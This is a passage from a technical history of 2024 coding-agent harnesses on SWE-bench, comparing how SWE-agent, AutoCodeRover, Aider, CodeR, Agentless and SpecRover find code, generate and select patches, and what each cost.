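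The result on Lite is less certain. Yang and colleagues report 13.00%, or 39 tasks, but their breakdowns by project and by how the runs ended each add up to 35, which would be 11.7%. Either figure is well above the 4.33% that Opus scored with retrieval.

So the harness as a whole worked for a second model, but the team did not run Opus in a plain shell, which makes it harder to say whether the interface itself helped. With GPT-4 Turbo, more than half of the improvement had come from the plain shell and a demonstration, and the same could be true of Opus. The $4 cap also affected Opus more because it was the more expensive model, at $2.59 per solved task on Full. Over half of its recorded runs hit the cap, compared with about 30% for GPT-4 Turbo. Opus might have scored higher with as many steps as GPT-4 Turbo.

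Weaker models did not benefit in the same way. Yang and colleagues tried several, including the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, and found that they performed poorly. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, which left little room for a history of commands and outputs.

Parts of the interface soon spread to other harnesses. Wang and colleagues adapted OpenHands' file-editing tools from SWE-agent and Aider, an open-source coding assistant. They kept the edit command and the scrolling viewer. Their rule was to add a special tool only when the model could not easily write the code itself, as when replacing particular lines in a file, or when the task required another model.

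## April to June 2024: searching program structure and dividing the work

SWE-agent's search commands treat a project as text, so a search for `clean` finds every line containing that word, including function definitions, calls and comments. AutoCodeRover, which Zhang and colleagues presented in April 2024, looks up classes and functions instead, and it solved about as many tasks as SWE-agent for about a sixth of the cost. In May, Aider got a higher score with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, partly by starting again whenever a patch failed some basic checks. In June, CodeR combined the tools of SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover and divided the work among five roles. It solved 85 of the 300 Lite tasks with the same GPT-4 Turbo snapshot that had solved 54 in SWE-agent.

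### Looking up code by name

Before Python runs a file, it turns the text into an abstract syntax tree. Each class is a node in this tree, and its methods, the functions defined inside it, are nodes beneath it. Each node records where its code starts and ends. AutoCodeRover builds these trees for the project's files, so it can return one complete method without the surrounding code.

The model can call seven search functions:

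| Search functions | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| `search_class`, `search_class_in_file` | The signature of the class |
| `search_method`, `search_method_in_class`, `search_method_in_file` | The full code of the method |
| `search_code`, `search_code_in_file` | The matching code, with three lines on either side |

A class's signature is an outline that lists its methods without their code. Zhang and colleagues preferred showing the model this outline to cutting off a long class at a fixed length, because the model can then retrieve the methods it needs. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo scrolled 21 times through the SymPy class `Derivative`, which an outline would probably have made unnecessary.

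These searches need a name to start from, and users often supply one. One SymPy issue mentions the class `Permutation` twice, and a Django issue gives a method, a package and a snippet of code. The model works outward from such names in layers:

1. It reads the issue and requests all the searches it considers necessary, often several at once.
2. The harness runs them and adds the results to the context.
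3. The harness asks the model whether it now has enough code to understand the issue. If not, the model requests more searches, using any new names it has found.
4. Once the model has enough, it lists the places that probably need editing. The harness allows at most ten rounds of searching.

Zhang and colleagues chose to search in layers as a compromise between running a single search and running every possible search at once. A single search may return a method that looks relevant but does not contain the cause of the bug. Running every search at once may return more code than the model can interpret, or even fit into its context window.

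A second agent, using the same model with different instructions, then writes the patch from the issue, the list of places and the full search history. If the patch is in the wrong format, does not fit the code or has a syntax error, the agent tries again, up to three attempts. The harness then outputs the best patch. In this standard version, AutoCodeRover never runs the project's code, so the model can't check whether its patch fixes the bug.

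### A feature request in Django

One Lite task shows how the layers work. A user asked Django's developers to include the invalid choice in the error message for `ModelChoiceField`, a form field that accepts one item from a list.

GPT-4 Turbo first looked up this class and a related one, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`. It also guessed that a method called `clean` handled the checking. `ModelChoiceField` had no such method, but its outline listed two that the issue had not mentioned, `to_python` and `validate`. The results also showed that `ModelMultipleChoiceField` already included the invalid value in its own message.

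In the next layer the model read both methods. It chose `to_python`, which raised the error without the value, and ended the search. The patch agent inserted the value directly into the message. The developers had instead passed it to the error as a parameter, but both versions pass the tests.

### Similar scores at a lower cost

Zhang and colleagues compared AutoCodeRover with SWE-agent on Lite and Full, and with both SWE-agent and Devin on the 570 tasks that Cognition had used:

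| Task set | AutoCodeRover | SWE-agent | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite (300 tasks) | 57 (19.00%) | 54 (18.00%) | not available |
| Full (2,294 tasks) | 285 (12.42%) | 286 (12.47%) | not available |
| Devin's sample (570 tasks) | 72 (12.63%) | 77 (13.51%) | 79 (13.86%) |

None of these gaps is large enough to show that one harness was better. The model was also not quite the same, since AutoCodeRover used the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo and SWE-agent used the November 2023 one.

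The difference in cost is much clearer. On Lite, AutoCodeRover averaged 37,000 tokens and $0.43 per task, while SWE-agent averaged 245,000 tokens and $2.51. Including failed attempts, each fix cost about $2.26 with AutoCodeRover and $13.94 with SWE-agent. AutoCodeRover solved 50 tasks with fewer than 30,000 tokens each, whereas two thirds of SWE-agent's solved tasks took more than 100,000. SWE-agent runs one command per model call and resends the history each time, while AutoCodeRover can fetch several methods in one round and uses no tokens on running tests.

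On Lite, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent solved 31 of the same tasks. AutoCodeRover alone solved another 26, and SWE-agent alone solved another 23. Zhang and colleagues credit the 26 to precise searching, as in a Django task where the model looked up three methods at once. They attribute most of the 23 to search functions that AutoCodeRover lacked. In another Django task, for example, the model kept trying to call a `search_file` function that did not exist.

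Much of this difference is probably random, however. Two runs of SWE-agent with the same settings differ in outcome on about 36 Lite tasks, and the two harnesses had different outcomes on 49. The different search methods may therefore explain only a minority of those 49.

Over three runs, AutoCodeRover reached a pass@3 score of 26.0% on Lite, or 78 tasks, though not all of the patches that passed the tests were correct fixes. Zhang and colleagues then sorted all 300 tasks by the best of the three runs:

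| Best result in three runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Solved | 78 |
| Edited all the right methods, but incorrectly | 88 |
| Edited the right file, but missed at least one of the right places | 60 |
| Edited the wrong file | 54 |
| Produced no usable patch | 20 |

In 88 of the 222 failures (40%), the model found the right methods but still got the fix wrong, so better searching would not have helped much. When the model picked the wrong file or produced no patch, the issue often named few classes, methods or files. Some of those issues contained a short example that triggered the bug, which suggested another way to find the code.

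### Finding a bug from test results

Spectrum-based fault localization finds suspicious code by recording which parts of a program each test runs. Code that runs in failing tests but rarely in passing ones is more likely to contain the bug. Rezaalipour and Furia (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs*, tested seven localization techniques on 135 bugs from 13 projects and found the spectrum-based ones the most effective.

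The Ochiai formula, one of the standard ways to calculate the score, uses three counts. F is the total number of failing tests, f is the number of failing tests that run a given piece of code, and p is the number of passing tests that run it. Then

suspiciousness = f / √(F × (f + p)).

The score is 1 if every failing test runs the code and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it. Suppose an invented project for reading tables has two failing tests and ten passing ones:

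| Function | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_command` | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| `format_errors` | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `open_file` | 2 | 10 | 0.41 |
| `write_table` | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Both failing tests call `open_file`, but so do all the passing ones, which makes it less suspicious than `parse_command`. The ranking is only a clue, because a bug in `open_file` that affected just one unusual kind of file could produce the same counts.

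The method also requires at least one failing test, but a project normally has no test that fails because of a bug a user has just reported. SWE-bench's hidden FAIL_TO_PASS tests would meet this requirement.

Zhang and colleagues gave these tests to AutoCodeRover in a separate experiment. The harness identified the five most suspicious methods and showed them to the model along with the issue. Solved Lite tasks rose from 57 (19%) to 66 (22%), at $0.47 per task.

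One of the tasks gained involved a Django bug that could lose data when a program saved two linked records. The issue's example used two classes, `Product` and `Order`. Without the list of suspicious methods, the model searched for those two names, which had nothing to do with the cause. With the list, it looked up the third and fifth methods on it, whose names fitted the issue's description. The developers had fixed the bug by changing the third.

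The 22% is not a fair leaderboard result, because a system on the leaderboard must work without the developers' tests for the issue. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of localization, because the harness ran the tests on each patch and prompted the model for a new one if any failed, up to three times. Checking patches against the tests used for grading could account for the whole gain of nine tasks.

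### Aider: a map of the project and repeated attempts

Aider normally works with a programmer who approves each change. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, had it accept every suggestion automatically for the benchmark. *How aider scored SOTA 26.3% on SWE Bench Lite* (Aider, 2024) reports that Aider solved 79 tasks, more than any earlier entry on the leaderboard.

Aider gives the model a map of the project instead of search commands. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains how the harness makes one:

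1. A parser called tree-sitter builds a syntax tree for each file and finds where the code defines and uses each class, function and variable.
2. The harness links the files in a graph according to which ones depend on which.
3. A ranking algorithm uses the graph to pick out the most important parts. These tend to be the names that the rest of the code refers to most often.
4. The harness prints the lines that define them until it reaches a limit, by default 1,000 tokens.

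Part of the map of Aider's own code looks like this:

```
aider/coders/base_coder.py:
⋮...
│class Coder:
⋮...
│    def abs_root_path(self, path):
⋮...
│    def run(self, with_message=None):
```

The model reads the map and the issue, then names the files to edit. Aider adds their full text to the conversation. In 2023, Aider relied on users to choose these files. On Lite, the model found the right file in 70.3% of tasks, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4 Turbo's retrieval baseline, though Aider and the baseline used different models. The map also helps when an issue names no code, because it gives the model names to choose from. But a 1,000-token map can cover only a tiny part of a large project, so it may omit a rarely used file.

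Aider has several edit formats and picks one to suit the model. In a search-and-replace block, the model copies the lines it is changing and writes the new lines below them. The harness finds the old lines in the file and replaces them, so the model doesn't need line numbers. According to *Claude 3 beats GPT-4 on Aider's code editing benchmark* (2024), Aider used these blocks with the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It used unified diffs, a standard patch format, with GPT-4 Turbo. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 couldn't manage either format and had to send back whole files.

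The choice of edit format can matter a great deal. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that switching `gpt-4-1106-preview`, the snapshot SWE-agent used, from search-and-replace blocks to unified diffs raised its score from 20% to 61%. The number of tasks in which the model left a comment in place of required code fell from 12 to 4. These results come from Aider's own benchmark. On SWE-bench, most of GPT-4 Turbo's patches in the retrieval baseline could not be applied, so a format that works well in one harness may fail in another.

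After each edit, Aider runs a linter and asks the model to fix any serious errors. It also runs the project's existing tests and asks the model to fix anything it has broken. Gauthier called a patch plausible if all the edits had gone through and no linter or test errors remained. If a patch was not plausible, the harness discarded it and started again, alternating between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus for up to six attempts. If none of the six was plausible, it submitted the patch with the fewest editing and linting problems.

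| Attempt | Model | Patches submitted from this attempt | Tasks solved | Total solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 208 | 61 | 61 (20.3%) |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 49 | 10 | 71 (23.7%) |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 20 | 3 | 74 (24.7%) |
| 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 2 | 76 (25.3%) |
| 5 | GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 78 (26.0%) |
| 6 | Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 1 | 79 (26.3%) |

GPT-4o's first attempt produced 61 of the 79 fixes, enough to tie Amazon's Q Developer Agent, then at the top of the leaderboard. In a separate run using only GPT-4o and the same retry process, it scored 25.0%, or 75 tasks. This suggests that the retries added about 14 fixes and the second model only about four.

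The retries helped mainly when a patch had obvious faults. Of the 208 patches the harness accepted on the first attempt, 147 failed the hidden tests. The project's existing tests can show that a patch has broken something else, but they usually don't cover the reported bug.

Despite the retries, Aider's 26.3% is a pass@1 score, so it is not comparable with AutoCodeRover's pass@3 score of 26.0%. Aider's comparison chart at first used a pass@3 score for AutoCodeRover. Aider corrected this on 30 May, noting that AutoCodeRover's GitHub page had not labelled the score clearly.

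### CodeR: five roles and a fixed plan

CodeR, which Chen, Lin and colleagues presented in *CODER* (2024), divides a task among five agents. All of them use the same model, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, but each has its own instructions and its own set of commands:

- The manager chooses a plan, reads the final report and decides whether to submit the patch, try another plan or give up.
- The reproducer writes a script that makes the bug appear.
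- The fault localizer looks for the code responsible.
- The editor reads more of the code and changes it.
- The verifier runs the script and the project's existing tests.

Most of the commands came from earlier harnesses. Ten are SWE-agent's, including those for opening, scrolling and editing files. Seven are modified versions of AutoCodeRover's searches, and they include a file search because AutoCodeRover had failed some tasks without one. Chen, Lin and colleagues added commands for choosing a plan, ranking suspicious code, running tests and writing a report for the next agent. Another new command finds the most similar past issue and shows how developers fixed it. The researchers divided the commands among the agents because they expected a model to choose better from a shorter list.

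The plans are graphs, stored in a file that the harness can read. Each step names an agent, its job, which agent goes next if the job succeeds, and which goes next if it fails. In Plan A the work passes from the reproducer to the fault localizer, then to the editor and the verifier. If the reproducer can't make the bug appear, the work goes straight to the editor. Plan B is for simple issues and tries to solve them directly.

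CodeR's manager may choose a plan but not write one. It is instructed to use Plan A if the user has supplied a test and Plan B otherwise. The harness enforces the order of the steps, so the model can't skip one. In SWE-agent, the model decides each step as it goes and could ignore a plan in its prompt. Chen, Lin and colleagues also designed a plan that returns to the editor when tests fail, but to save money they used only Plans A and B in their experiments.

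To rank suspicious code, CodeR needs a failing test, and the reproducer's script can serve as one. This makes the method usable without the hidden tests, which AutoCodeRover's version had required. CodeR then combines the result with a text search:

score = λ × Ochiai score + (1 − λ) × BM25 score.

Here the BM25 score is the file's share of the total BM25 relevance of all files. Each score can break ties in the other, because the Ochiai formula gives the same score to any two pieces of code that the same tests run, and BM25 gives the same score to everything in one file. Chen, Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.99. If two functions tie at 0.8165 on the Ochiai formula, and their files have 10% and 4% of the BM25 relevance, their combined scores are 0.8093 and 0.8087, so the function in the file that better matches the issue ranks first.

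Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this ranking on the 104 Lite issues for which the reproducer had written a working script that ran some of the project's code. The table gives the share for which the right function came first or in the top five:

| Ranking method | First place | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai alone | 6.6% | 18.2% |
| BM25 alone | 12.3% | 34.0% |
| Combined, with λ = 0.99 | 16.5% | 35.9% |

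The combination was much better than Ochiai alone but only slightly better than BM25. The harness shows the agents the top five functions, and in that range adding the Ochiai score improved on BM25 by about two issues out of 104. A λ of 0.01, which gives nearly all the weight to BM25, would have reached 39.3%. Coverage probably also helped by limiting the candidates, since all three rankings seem to include only code that the tests had run. For 31% of the issues, though, that code did not include the function that needed fixing.

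CodeR solved 85 tasks on Lite, or 28.33%, at an average cost of $3.09 per task. Chen, Lin and colleagues also graded the published patches of several harnesses in their own test environment, where CodeR's count fell from 85 to 82, Aider's from 79 to 74 and SWE-agent's from 54 to 50. CodeR's lead over SWE-agent was therefore about the same in both environments, at 31 and 32 tasks.

### Localization, reproduction or more calls

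CodeR and SWE-agent used the same model snapshot on the same tasks, so the difference of 31 tasks is good evidence that the harness mattered. The multiple is 1.57. Finding out which part of CodeR was responsible is harder. Chen, Lin and colleagues removed parts of it and reran it on 50 randomly chosen Lite tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved, of 50 | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
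| Full CodeR | 11 (22%) | 30.4 | $3.09 |
| No fault localization | 7 (14%) | 30.0 | $3.19 |
| No separate roles or task graph | 5 (10%) | 18.5 | $2.05 |

If CodeR varies as much between runs as SWE-agent does, two runs of the same setup would get different results on about six of the 50 tasks, and their totals would often differ by two or three. Removing fault localization lost four tasks, which could easily be chance. Removing the roles and the graph lost six, which is more convincing evidence of a real effect, but that version also made 40% fewer calls and may have skipped the reproduction and verification steps.

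More calls alone probably don't explain CodeR's lead over SWE-agent. On Lite, CodeR made about 30 calls per task to SWE-agent's 22, and cost 23% more. Running SWE-agent twice and using the hidden tests to pick the better patch each time would have cost about $5.02 per task and solved only about 72 tasks, compared with CodeR's 85. Extra calls can still help when a harness uses them to replace visibly broken patches, as GPT-4o's rise from 61 to about 75 solved tasks in Aider suggests.

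There is more evidence that better localization raises scores in general than that it raised CodeR's. *LocAgent* (2025), a study of methods for finding the code behind an issue, used Agentless as its baseline and found that more accurate localization led to more solved issues. However, AutoCodeRover scored about the same as SWE-agent, although its searches cost far less. In 88 of its failures, AutoCodeRover found the right methods but still didn't fix the issue, and the standard version had no way to test a fix.

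Nobody tested CodeR's reproduction step separately. The step was not new, since SWE-agent already prompted the model to reproduce the bug, and more than half of its successful runs on Full began that way. CodeR made reproduction a separate job for issues that went through Plan A, and used the script both to find suspicious code and to check the patch. Other systems reached similar scores without this step. Martinez and Franch list Alibaba's Lingma Agent, which has no reproduction step, at 33% on Lite, although the comparison with CodeR does not control for the model.

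## July to October 2024: fixed pipelines that sample, test and select

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many later harnesses used it in place of GPT-4 Turbo, so a better model could explain their higher scores. SWE-agent was run on Lite with both models, which allows a comparison within one harness. It solved 55 tasks (18.33%) with GPT-4o and 54 (18.00%) with GPT-4 Turbo, according to the results collected in *Agentless*. With GPT-4o, it used about twice as many tokens per task, and its patches covered the right file slightly less often (58.3% of tasks, compared with 61.0%).

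Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4o may do relatively better in other harnesses. Aider, for example, solved 61 tasks with GPT-4o on its first attempt. Even so, switching to GPT-4o added just one task in SWE-agent, so the change of model alone is unlikely to explain why other harnesses solved 90 or more by October.

The best documented of these pipelines is Agentless, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and three colleagues at the University of Illinois presented in July. Its harness gives the model a fixed series of prompts rather than letting it choose the next step, collects 40 patches, and selects one using tests and a vote.

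### From file names to lines

Agentless finds the code to change in three steps, and each step shows the model less of the project in more detail:

1. The harness prints the project's folders and file names as an indented tree. From this and the issue, without seeing any code, the model lists the files most likely to need changes. The harness combines that list with the results of a similarity search and keeps three files.
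2. The model reads a skeleton of these files, which shows the headers of classes and functions but leaves out the code inside the functions. It lists the classes and functions worth examining.
3. The model reads the full code of those and names the places to edit. The harness repeats this step four times with some randomness, which gives four sets of locations.

The similarity search is a form of dense retrieval, which Jimenez and colleagues had rejected partly because files are so long. Agentless avoids that problem by splitting files into chunks of 512 tokens, after skipping any folders that the model considers irrelevant to the issue. It then compares the list of numbers for each chunk, a, with the list for the issue, b:

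cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

Xia's team measured how often all the places that the developers had edited were still in view after each step:

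| Step | Tasks with all the right places in view | Lines of code in view | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three files, from the names alone | 78.67% | 3,221 | $0.02 |
| Three files, from similarity alone | 70.33% | 3,622 | $0.04 |
| Three files, from both | 81.67% | 3,424 | $0.06 |
| Classes and functions | 58.33% | 698 | $0.02 |
| Edit locations, all four sets together | 56.33% | 342 | $0.07 |

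File names were enough in 236 of the 300 tasks, a surprisingly good result for a method that reads no code. GPT-4o may have relied partly on memory, since its training data probably included popular projects such as Django. OpenAI has not released the data, so the team could not check.

Most of the loss comes at the second step, where the count falls from 245 tasks to 175. The pipeline never goes back, so it can't recover a function that the model leaves out at that step. Still, the skeleton did better than showing the model the three files in full, which kept the right locations in only 53.67% of tasks and cost $0.15 instead of $0.02. SWE-agent had also scored lower when its viewer displayed whole files.

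### Forty patches and one test

For each of the four sets of locations, the harness shows the model the code there with ten lines on either side. The model writes ten patches per set in Aider's search-and-replace format. For the first patch, it always picks the most probable next token. For the other nine, the harness raises the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, so that the patches differ.

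The model also writes 40 candidate reproduction tests from the issue text. Each is a short program that should print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present, "Issue resolved" if it is gone, and "Other issues" if something unexpected happens. The harness runs all 40 on the unchanged project and keeps those that print "Issue reproduced". It then strips out comments, spacing and differences in test names, and selects the most common version.

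It then selects a patch as follows:

1. It runs the project's existing tests on the unchanged code and keeps those that pass. The model removes any that a correct fix might have to change. What remains are the regression tests.
2. It runs these on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
3. It runs the reproduction test on the surviving patches and keeps those for which it prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, it ignores this test.
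4. It rewrites each remaining patch in a standard form, without comments or differences in layout, and submits the one with the most copies.

SWE-bench has a list of tests that should keep passing, PASS_TO_PASS, but its maintainers ask harness builders not to use it. Agentless instead had the model choose the regression tests, and solved 96 Lite tasks. It would have solved 98 with the official list.

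### One issue worked through

The astropy issue about lower-case commands in QDP tables shows what each filter can do. The counts and results below are invented. Suppose the model picks `qdp.py` from the file tree, finds the function that recognizes commands, and writes 40 patches. It also writes a reproduction test that loads a table containing the line `read serr 1 2` and prints "Issue resolved" only if the table has its error columns.

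| What the patch does | Copies | Regression tests failed | Reproduction test prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects lower case instead of upper case | 14 | 3 | not run |
| Skips any line it cannot read | 11 | 0 | Issue reproduced |
| Ignores case when matching commands | 9 | 0 | Issue resolved |
| Converts the whole file to upper case first | 4 | 0 | Issue resolved |
| Two unrelated edits | 1 each | 0 | Issue reproduced |

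The first patch, which is the mistake Claude 2 actually made, would win a vote among all 40 patches. But it breaks upper-case commands, so it fails the regression tests. The patch that skips unreadable lines would win a vote among those left. It stops the crash but loses the error values, so it fails the reproduction test. The correct patch then wins by nine votes to four.

Converting the whole file to upper case could damage any text in the table, but neither kind of test in this example checks for that, so the choice of patch still depends on the last vote. If the model had written that patch more often than the correct one, Agentless would have submitted it.

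### What the tests added

Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024), in *SpecRover*, give the score of the first version of Agentless as 27.33% on Lite, or 82 tasks, at $0.34 each. The October version solved 96 tasks (32.00%) at $0.70 each. Xia's team then removed parts of the selection process from the October version:

| Selection method | Tasks solved | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 (25.67%) | $0.00 |
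| Regression tests, then vote | 81 (27.00%) | $0.01 |
| Regression tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 (32.00%) | $0.25 |

Reproduction tests account for 15 of the 19 additional tasks solved through testing, and probably for most of the improvement since July. Without them, the October version solved 81 tasks, almost the same as the 82 in July. Ruan and colleagues describe the July version as having two phases, localization and repair, while the October version has a third for validating patches.

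These differences are easier to trust than similar gaps between two runs of SWE-agent. The selection methods can be compared on the same patches, so random variation in patch writing should not affect the comparison much. Still, the gain of four from regression tests is small.

The reproduction tests were also expensive by this pipeline's standards. Finding the locations cost $0.15 per task, writing the patches $0.29, and writing the reproduction tests $0.25. Over 300 tasks, the tests cost $75 and added 15 fixes, or $5 per added fix. The whole run averaged $2.19 per fix, compared with $13.80 for SWE-agent with GPT-4o.

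### Why unreliable tests still helped

Most of the reproduction tests were wrong. Agentless produced one for 213 of the 300 tasks, but when Xia's team ran them on the developers' own fixes, only 94 printed "Issue resolved", the right output for a correct fix. The team attributes some of the failures to issues that lack enough detail about the behavior the user wants.

A wrong test often does no harm, because the harness ignores a test that no patch passes. Ruan and colleagues give an example from SpecRover, their successor to AutoCodeRover. It involves the SymPy issue about the `kind` property of `Derivative`, on which GPT-4 Turbo had run out of budget in SWE-agent. The model wrote a test that compared `kind` with a string, but `kind` is an object, so the comparison could never succeed. If Agentless had used this test, all 40 patches would have failed it, and Agentless would have gone back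 to choosing by the regression tests and the vote.

A wrong test does damage only if it rejects the correct patches and accepts an incorrect one that also passed the regression tests, because the correct patches are then excluded from the vote. This must happen less often than a useful test improves the result, since the net effect was 15 more fixes. Xia's team reports only that net figure, so the number of correct patches lost this way is unknown.

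Writing more candidate tests helped Agentless only slightly. With one candidate per issue, it had usable tests for 100 tasks and solved 90 overall. With 40 candidates, it had usable tests for 213 and solved 96. The number of tests that the developers' fix passed rose noticeably between one candidate and five but changed little after that, so most of the additional tests were wrong. The six extra fixes are weak evidence that the additional tests were worth having.

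### 96 tasks solved, 126 within reach

Agentless solved 80 tasks with four patches per task, one for each set of locations. With 40 patches per task it solved 96, and the score stopped rising beyond about that number.

The vote explains much of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each patch has a 10% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being one particular wrong patch that the tests cannot detect. The chance of having at least one correct patch among n is

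1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 34% for four patches and 98.5% for 40. But those 40 patches will contain about four correct copies and 12 of the wrong one, so the wrong one will usually win. Additional patches make this result more certain, even as they make it more likely that a correct patch is somewhere in the pile.

For 126 tasks (42.0%), at least one candidate patch passed the hidden tests. Agentless submitted a passing patch for 96 of these tasks (76%). For the other 30, the model had written a passing patch, but the harness chose one that failed. Voting alone would have selected a passing patch for 77 of the 126 tasks (61%).

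Better selection could therefore have added up to 30 tasks, twice as many as the reproduction tests added. The real limit is probably lower, because some issues don't specify what the hidden tests require, so the harness could not have identified the right patch. Some passing patches may also be wrong, since *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found inadequate tests in 23 of the Lite tasks. The remaining 174 tasks had no passing candidate, and for those Agentless needed to choose better places to edit or generate better patches.

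The way the harness divides up its attempts also seems to matter:

| Source of the 40 patches | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One set of locations | 88 |
| Four sets merged into one prompt | 85 |
| Four separate sets, ten patches each | 96 |

Merging the sets put the same locations in a longer prompt, and the model solved 11 fewer tasks. Keeping the sets separate gave shorter prompts and more varied patches. These setups required new patches, so chance may account for part of the difference.

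### Other harnesses with GPT-4o

Other harnesses also scored well above SWE-agent with GPT-4o. The table gives their results on Lite, along with how often the submitted patch covered the file and function that the developers had changed:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Right file | Right function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 55 (18.33%) | 58.3% | 42.3% |
| Moatless | 74 (24.67%) | 73.0% | 52.0% |
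| SIMA | 83 (27.67%) | 79.0% | 54.0% |
| Agentless with RepoGraph | 89 (29.67%) | 71.0% | 51.3% |
| AutoCodeRover v2 | 92 (30.67%) | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Agentless, October version | 96 (32.00%) | 69.7% | 52.0% |
| MentatBot | 114 (38.00%) | 69.3% | 53.3% |

*Agentless* notes that systems that edit the right places more often tend to solve more tasks, across all the systems it compares. That fits the step from SWE-agent to Moatless. But among Moatless and the harnesses that scored higher, the share of patches covering the right function stays between 51% and 54%, while the number of solved tasks rises from 74 to 114. These harnesses must have differed mainly in what they did after finding the function.

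Moatless, an open-source tool that moves the model through a set of defined states, cost only $0.14 per task. Martinez and Franch report that an individual developer, Alex Sima, built SIMA on top of it. SIMA runs several agents at different temperatures and submits the patch most similar to the others. It solved nine more tasks than Moatless at almost six times the cost. Sampling and voting seem to have helped there too, although Sima also organized the agents differently.

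RepoGraph gives the model a map of how parts of the code depend on one another. With RepoGraph added, an early version of Agentless solved 89 tasks, seven more than Agentless alone in July. The October version of Agentless did better without the map, which again suggests that testing helped more.

MentatBot, from the company AbanteAI, had the best result in this group but is the hardest to learn from, because its code is closed and its developers have published little about its design. It scored 38% on Lite in June, before Agentless appeared, which was the highest score at the time. It covered the right file about as often as Agentless did but solved 18 more tasks. *Agentless* mentions that MentatBot has a separate step for generating tests, which might explain part of its lead.

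Martinez and Franch counted 14 entries on the Lite leaderboard that used only GPT-4o. The median score was 28.8% and the best was 39.33%, the same score they list for MarsCode Agent, from the Chinese company ByteDance. MarsCode also samples several patches and chooses among them by vote. Xia's team says Agentless partly inspired this approach.

### What AutoCodeRover v2 added

The standard version of the original AutoCodeRover did not run the project's code, and in 88 of its failures it had found the right methods but written a bad fix. Ruan and colleagues designed SpecRover, also known as AutoCodeRover v2, to deal with this. It keeps the search functions of the first version and adds these parts:

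- A reproducer writes a test from the issue before the search begins.
- Each time the search returns a function, the model writes a short summary of how that function should behave once the issue is fixed. The patch writer receives the summary along with the location.
- A reviewer runs the test on the old code and the patched code, then judges both the patch and the test. If it rejects either, it explains why, and the model tries again.
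- The harness runs the existing tests on an approved patch and starts again if any fail, up to three times.
- If every patch has failed some test, a selector reads the issue and picks the most promising one. A correct fix can break an old test if it has to change the behavior that the test checks.

In the summaries, a complaint about the whole program becomes an instruction for one function. In a task from scikit-learn, a user reported that a scoring function crashed on text labels. The cause was in `check_array`, which converted its input to numbers. According to the summary, `check_array` should skip the conversion if the input contained non-numeric text.

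`check_array` had two such conversions, and the first patch dealt with only one. The reviewer ran the test, got the same error and pointed out that the code still converted the input further down. The second patch fixed both places. Agentless, by contrast, rejects a failed patch without giving the model any feedback on what went wrong.

The reviewer evaluates both the test and the patch, so it can also accept a good patch that fails a bad test. In the SymPy task, it approved the correct patch and rejected the test that had compared an object with a piece of text.

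The reviewer's judgment was far from reliable, though. Ruan and colleagues checked the 119 Lite tasks for which SpecRover had a reproduction test. The reviewer accepted both the patch and the test in 52, and 26 of those patches were correct. It withheld approval in the other 67, 16 of which had correct patches.

The 50% success rate among accepted patches is about 1.4 times SpecRover's own rate of 35% on the same 119 tasks. Ruan and colleagues instead compare it with Agentless's 27.33% in July, which gives a ratio of more than 1.8. That comparison is less fair because the Agentless figure covers all 300 tasks, and an issue for which the model can write a test is probably easier than most. The reviewer would be useful to a developer deciding which patches to read, but it missed 16 of the 42 correct ones.

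SpecRover's published score is 31.00% on Lite, or 93 tasks, at $0.65 each. Ruan and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this result and switched to GPT-4o only when Claude's service returned an error. With GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover v2 solved 92 tasks, as shown in the table above. In November, Ruan and colleagues reported 37.3% for an improved version but didn't name the model.

AutoCodeRover had solved 57 tasks in April with GPT-4 Turbo, so the second version with GPT-4o solved 1.6 times as many. Both the harness and the model changed, but SWE-agent's single extra task suggests that most of the gain came from the harness. Ruan and colleagues do not report how many tasks it solves with individual parts removed, so it is less clear which part contributed most. Without the project's existing tests, the share of accepted patches that were correct fell only from 50.0% to 48.3%. The Claude version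 of SpecRover also solved 12 tasks that none of the other leading open tools had solved. Six of these needed only one patch, which Ruan and colleagues credit to the summaries. The other six were solved after the reviewer or the existing tests had rejected a first attempt.

### Whether the model should choose its own steps

Xia's team presented Agentless as a challenge to the idea that fixing bugs requires an agent. They had three objections to agents. An agent's tools need careful design, and a badly designed one wastes calls. A run can take 30 or 40 turns, which makes it hard to find the turn where it went wrong. And models were poor at ignoring misleading information, so one early mistake could spoil every later step. SWE-agent's runs contain examples of these problems, such as the one-by-one search tool that used up budgets and the runs with dozens of rejected edits.

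Anthropic took the opposite approach that autumn when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave the model a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and let it choose the order of the steps. This agent scored 49% on Verified. Some runs took more than 100 turns, but Anthropic observed that the new model corrected itself more often than older ones and was less likely to repeat mistakes.

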